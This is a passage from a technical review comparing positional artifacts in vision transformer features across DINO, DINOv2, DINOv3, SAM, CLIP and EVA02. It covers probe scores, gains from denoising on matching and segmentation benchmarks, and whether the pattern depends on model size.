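Pawlowsky and colleagues' preferred interpretation is that self-supervised training preserves position better than supervised training does. Yang and colleagues suggest studying a different distinction, between local supervision, on patches or regions, and global supervision, on the whole image. The table allows a rough comparison of the two ideas, because DINO and SAM each combine one feature from either side:

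| | Loss on the whole image only | Loss on patches or regions |
|---|---|---|
| No labels or captions | DINO: 0.71 | MAE, DINOv2, DINOv3: 0.76 to 0.97 |
| Labels or captions | Plain vision transformer, CLIP, DeiT: 0.07 to 0.21 | SAM: 0.77 |

On micrographs, probe scores are low only for models that learned from labels or captions with a loss on the whole image. DINO scores high without a loss on its patches, so a model can keep position without one. SAM also scores high even though it was trained on labels, so such training does not always remove position, though SAM's pattern may be left over from its MAE pretraining.

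Scores on noise are stronger evidence of a difference between local and global training objectives. DINO, which has a global objective, drops to 0.52, while the models with a loss on patches or regions score between 0.70 and 0.98. A patch-level loss may therefore strengthen the positional pattern in a self-supervised model, even if the pattern does not require one.

EVA02 does not fit neatly into the table. It was trained to predict CLIP's patch features, which is a patch-level objective, yet its probe score is only 0.09. One possible reason is that a probe can detect little position information in CLIP's own features. Yang and colleagues note that EVA02's artifacts resemble CLIP's, especially in the later layers. Another possible reason is that Yang and colleagues' version of EVA02 was further trained on captions, which is a whole-image objective, and Pawlowsky and colleagues may have used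 the same version.

The comparison can suggest why the patterns differ, but it has too few models for each combination of training objective and model size to establish the cause. The models also differ in training data, training length and patch size. A fair test would require training the same architecture on the same images with each objective, then measuring the positional component of each resulting model.

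A low positional score alone does not justify choosing a supervised model, even for micrographs. Pawlowsky and colleagues segmented several micrographs from sparse labels, using features from DINO, DINOv2, MAE, SAM, CLIP, a label-trained model and their ALiBi version of DINOv2. With transformer features alone, self-supervised models such as DINOv2 did better than the supervised ones despite their stronger positional bias. When the researchers added older image filters, which have no such bias, the models with less positional bias did better. The ALiBi version was best in both cases. The researchers suggest that the filters already solve much of the problem, so the richer content of self-supervised features matters less and their positional errors matter more.

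### How much each model gains from removal

Ranking the models by how much they gain from denoising gives a different order from both the probe and the visual judgments. After denoising, a linear layer's score on the 150-class ADE20K benchmark rose by 3.8 points for DeiT-III, 1.4 for both DINO and DINOv2, 0.6 for CLIP and 0.4 for EVA02. DeiT-III's large gain fits its visible artifacts, but CLIP and EVA02 also had clear artifacts and gained less than DINO. The denoiser changes more than the positional pattern, so these gains do not measure the pattern's size.

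The matching test by Cuttano and colleagues is more informative for comparing DINOv2 with DINOv3. It uses SPair-71k, a benchmark of pairs of photographs with marked points on similar objects. A match counts as correct if it lies within a normalised distance *T* of the right place, so a larger *T* makes the test more lenient. The table gives the percentage of correct matches before and after projecting out the directions found on noise.

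| Model | *T* = 0.05 | *T* = 0.10 | *T* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 34.4 → 34.7 | 50.5 → 50.8 | 66.8 → 67.1 |
| DINOv3, small | 26.8 → 27.9 | 43.8 → 45.7 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| DINOv3, base | 29.2 → 32.3 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 59.8 → 66.4 |
| DINOv3, large | 32.7 → 33.6 | 50.6 → 52.0 | 66.4 → 68.6 |

At the most lenient threshold, the projection adds 0.3 points for DINOv2 and 6.6 for DINOv3-base, which reduces DINOv3-base's gap to DINOv2 from 7.0 points to 0.7. Most of this gap therefore comes from directions that the projection removes. At the strictest threshold, the projection closes about half of the gap.

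The gains also suggest that the projection mostly redirects matches that had gone to the wrong part of the image, rather than making nearly correct matches more precise. For DINOv3-base, the gain at *T* = 0.05 is 47% of the gain at *T* = 0.20. Before the correction, the matches within 0.05 were 49% of those within 0.20, so the additional correct matches are about as precise as the existing ones.

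Large differences in the strength of a pattern can look small when R² is close to its maximum of 1. From small DINOv2 to DINOv3, the probe score rises only from 0.86 to 0.97, but the unexplained variance falls from 14% to 3%, and the typical error in a predicted coordinate falls from 11% to 5% of the image's width. The difference between 0.3 and 6.6 apparently arises because DINOv3's pattern is strong enough to change many matches and DINOv2's is not, even though a probe can easily find both.

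The same reversal occurs in segmentation from one example. GF-SAM averaged 47.6 on nine datasets with DINOv2's features, slightly more than with DINOv3's. With the projection, DINOv3's average rose to 48.8. A stronger positional pattern can therefore hide an advantage in the rest of the features. In Cuttano and colleagues' segmentation method, which also groups patches within the image, DINOv3 scored 57.6 on COCO and DINOv2 scored 45.1.

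### Does the pattern depend on model size?

Yang and colleagues found similar-looking positional patterns in DINOv2 models from small to large. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2 and found high-norm outliers only in the three largest. The findings do not conflict, because a small model can have a positional pattern and no outliers. Yang and colleagues, however, presented their result as a departure from Darcet and colleagues' 2023 suggestion that artifacts occur only in large, sufficiently trained models.

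Outliers and positional patterns also develop differently within a network. In the giant DINOv2 model, outliers separated from other patches around layer 15 of 40, and they appeared only after a third of training. Positional patterns are visible in almost every layer of the models that Yang and colleagues plotted, which makes sense because those models receive position vectors at the input.

Base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models have outliers, which led Darcet and colleagues to conclude that the type of training seemed to matter as well as model size. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* mentions fairly frequent patches of large magnitude in DINOv3-H+, a larger model than any of the DINOv3 versions in the matching test. Those patches are a reason to check patch norms before comparing positional patterns across DINOv3 sizes.

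The probe scores show no consistent effect of size:

| Model | Micrographs | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, small | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| DINO, base | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

On micrographs and textures, the score rises with size in DINO and falls in DINOv2. On noise, it stays the same in both families.

DINOv2's score falls from 0.86 for the small model to 0.76 for the base model, but the base model's ramp could be just as strong or even stronger. The base model has 768 channels and the small one 384, while the probe learns from the same number of patches. If the ramp has ten times the variance of an ordinary channel, the channels are otherwise independent, and the probe learns from 60 patches, the formula behind the earlier estimates gives an R² of about 0.85 with 384 channels and 0.68 with 768. The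 additional channels alone would therefore lower the score by more than the observed 0.10.

By the same reasoning, equal scores on noise would require a stronger ramp in the base model. Real channels are not independent, so these calculations cannot be used to correct the published scores. They show, however, that a fair comparison needs either far more patches for each probe or the same number of channels for both models. Researchers could match the channels by, for example, reducing both sets of features to the same number of random directions before fitting the probe.

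The gains from removal do not rise or fall steadily with size either. At the most lenient threshold, they are 2.8 points for small DINOv3, 6.6 for base and 2.2 for large. Before the correction, 59.8% of matches were correct for both the small and base models. Afterwards, accuracy increases with size, from 62.6% for small to 66.4% for base and 68.6% for large. The base model seems to have had an unusually harmful positional pattern, or at least more variance in the directions that the projection removes.

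The projection may not have been comparable across sizes. Removing 500 directions eliminates just under half of the large model's total, but would eliminate about two thirds of the base model's 768. The small model has only 384 channels, so its projection must have removed fewer directions. Repeating the test with several numbers of directions for each model would show whether the peak at base size comes from the model or from the number of directions removed.

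Denoising also improved segmentation at every model size that Yang and colleagues tested, but this doesn't show that the positional component is equally large at every size.

Distillation makes it harder still to isolate the effect of size. Like the smaller DINOv3 models, the smaller DINOv2 models learned from the outputs of the largest model in their family. A distilled model can copy its teacher's fixed pattern, so the similar patterns across DINOv2 sizes may all come from the largest model. They do not show that each size would develop the same pattern on its own.

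The original DINO models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because each was trained without a larger teacher. Probe scores for the small and base models differ by at most 0.06, which suggests that size has little effect over this range. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are smaller than the DINOv2 models in which outliers appear.
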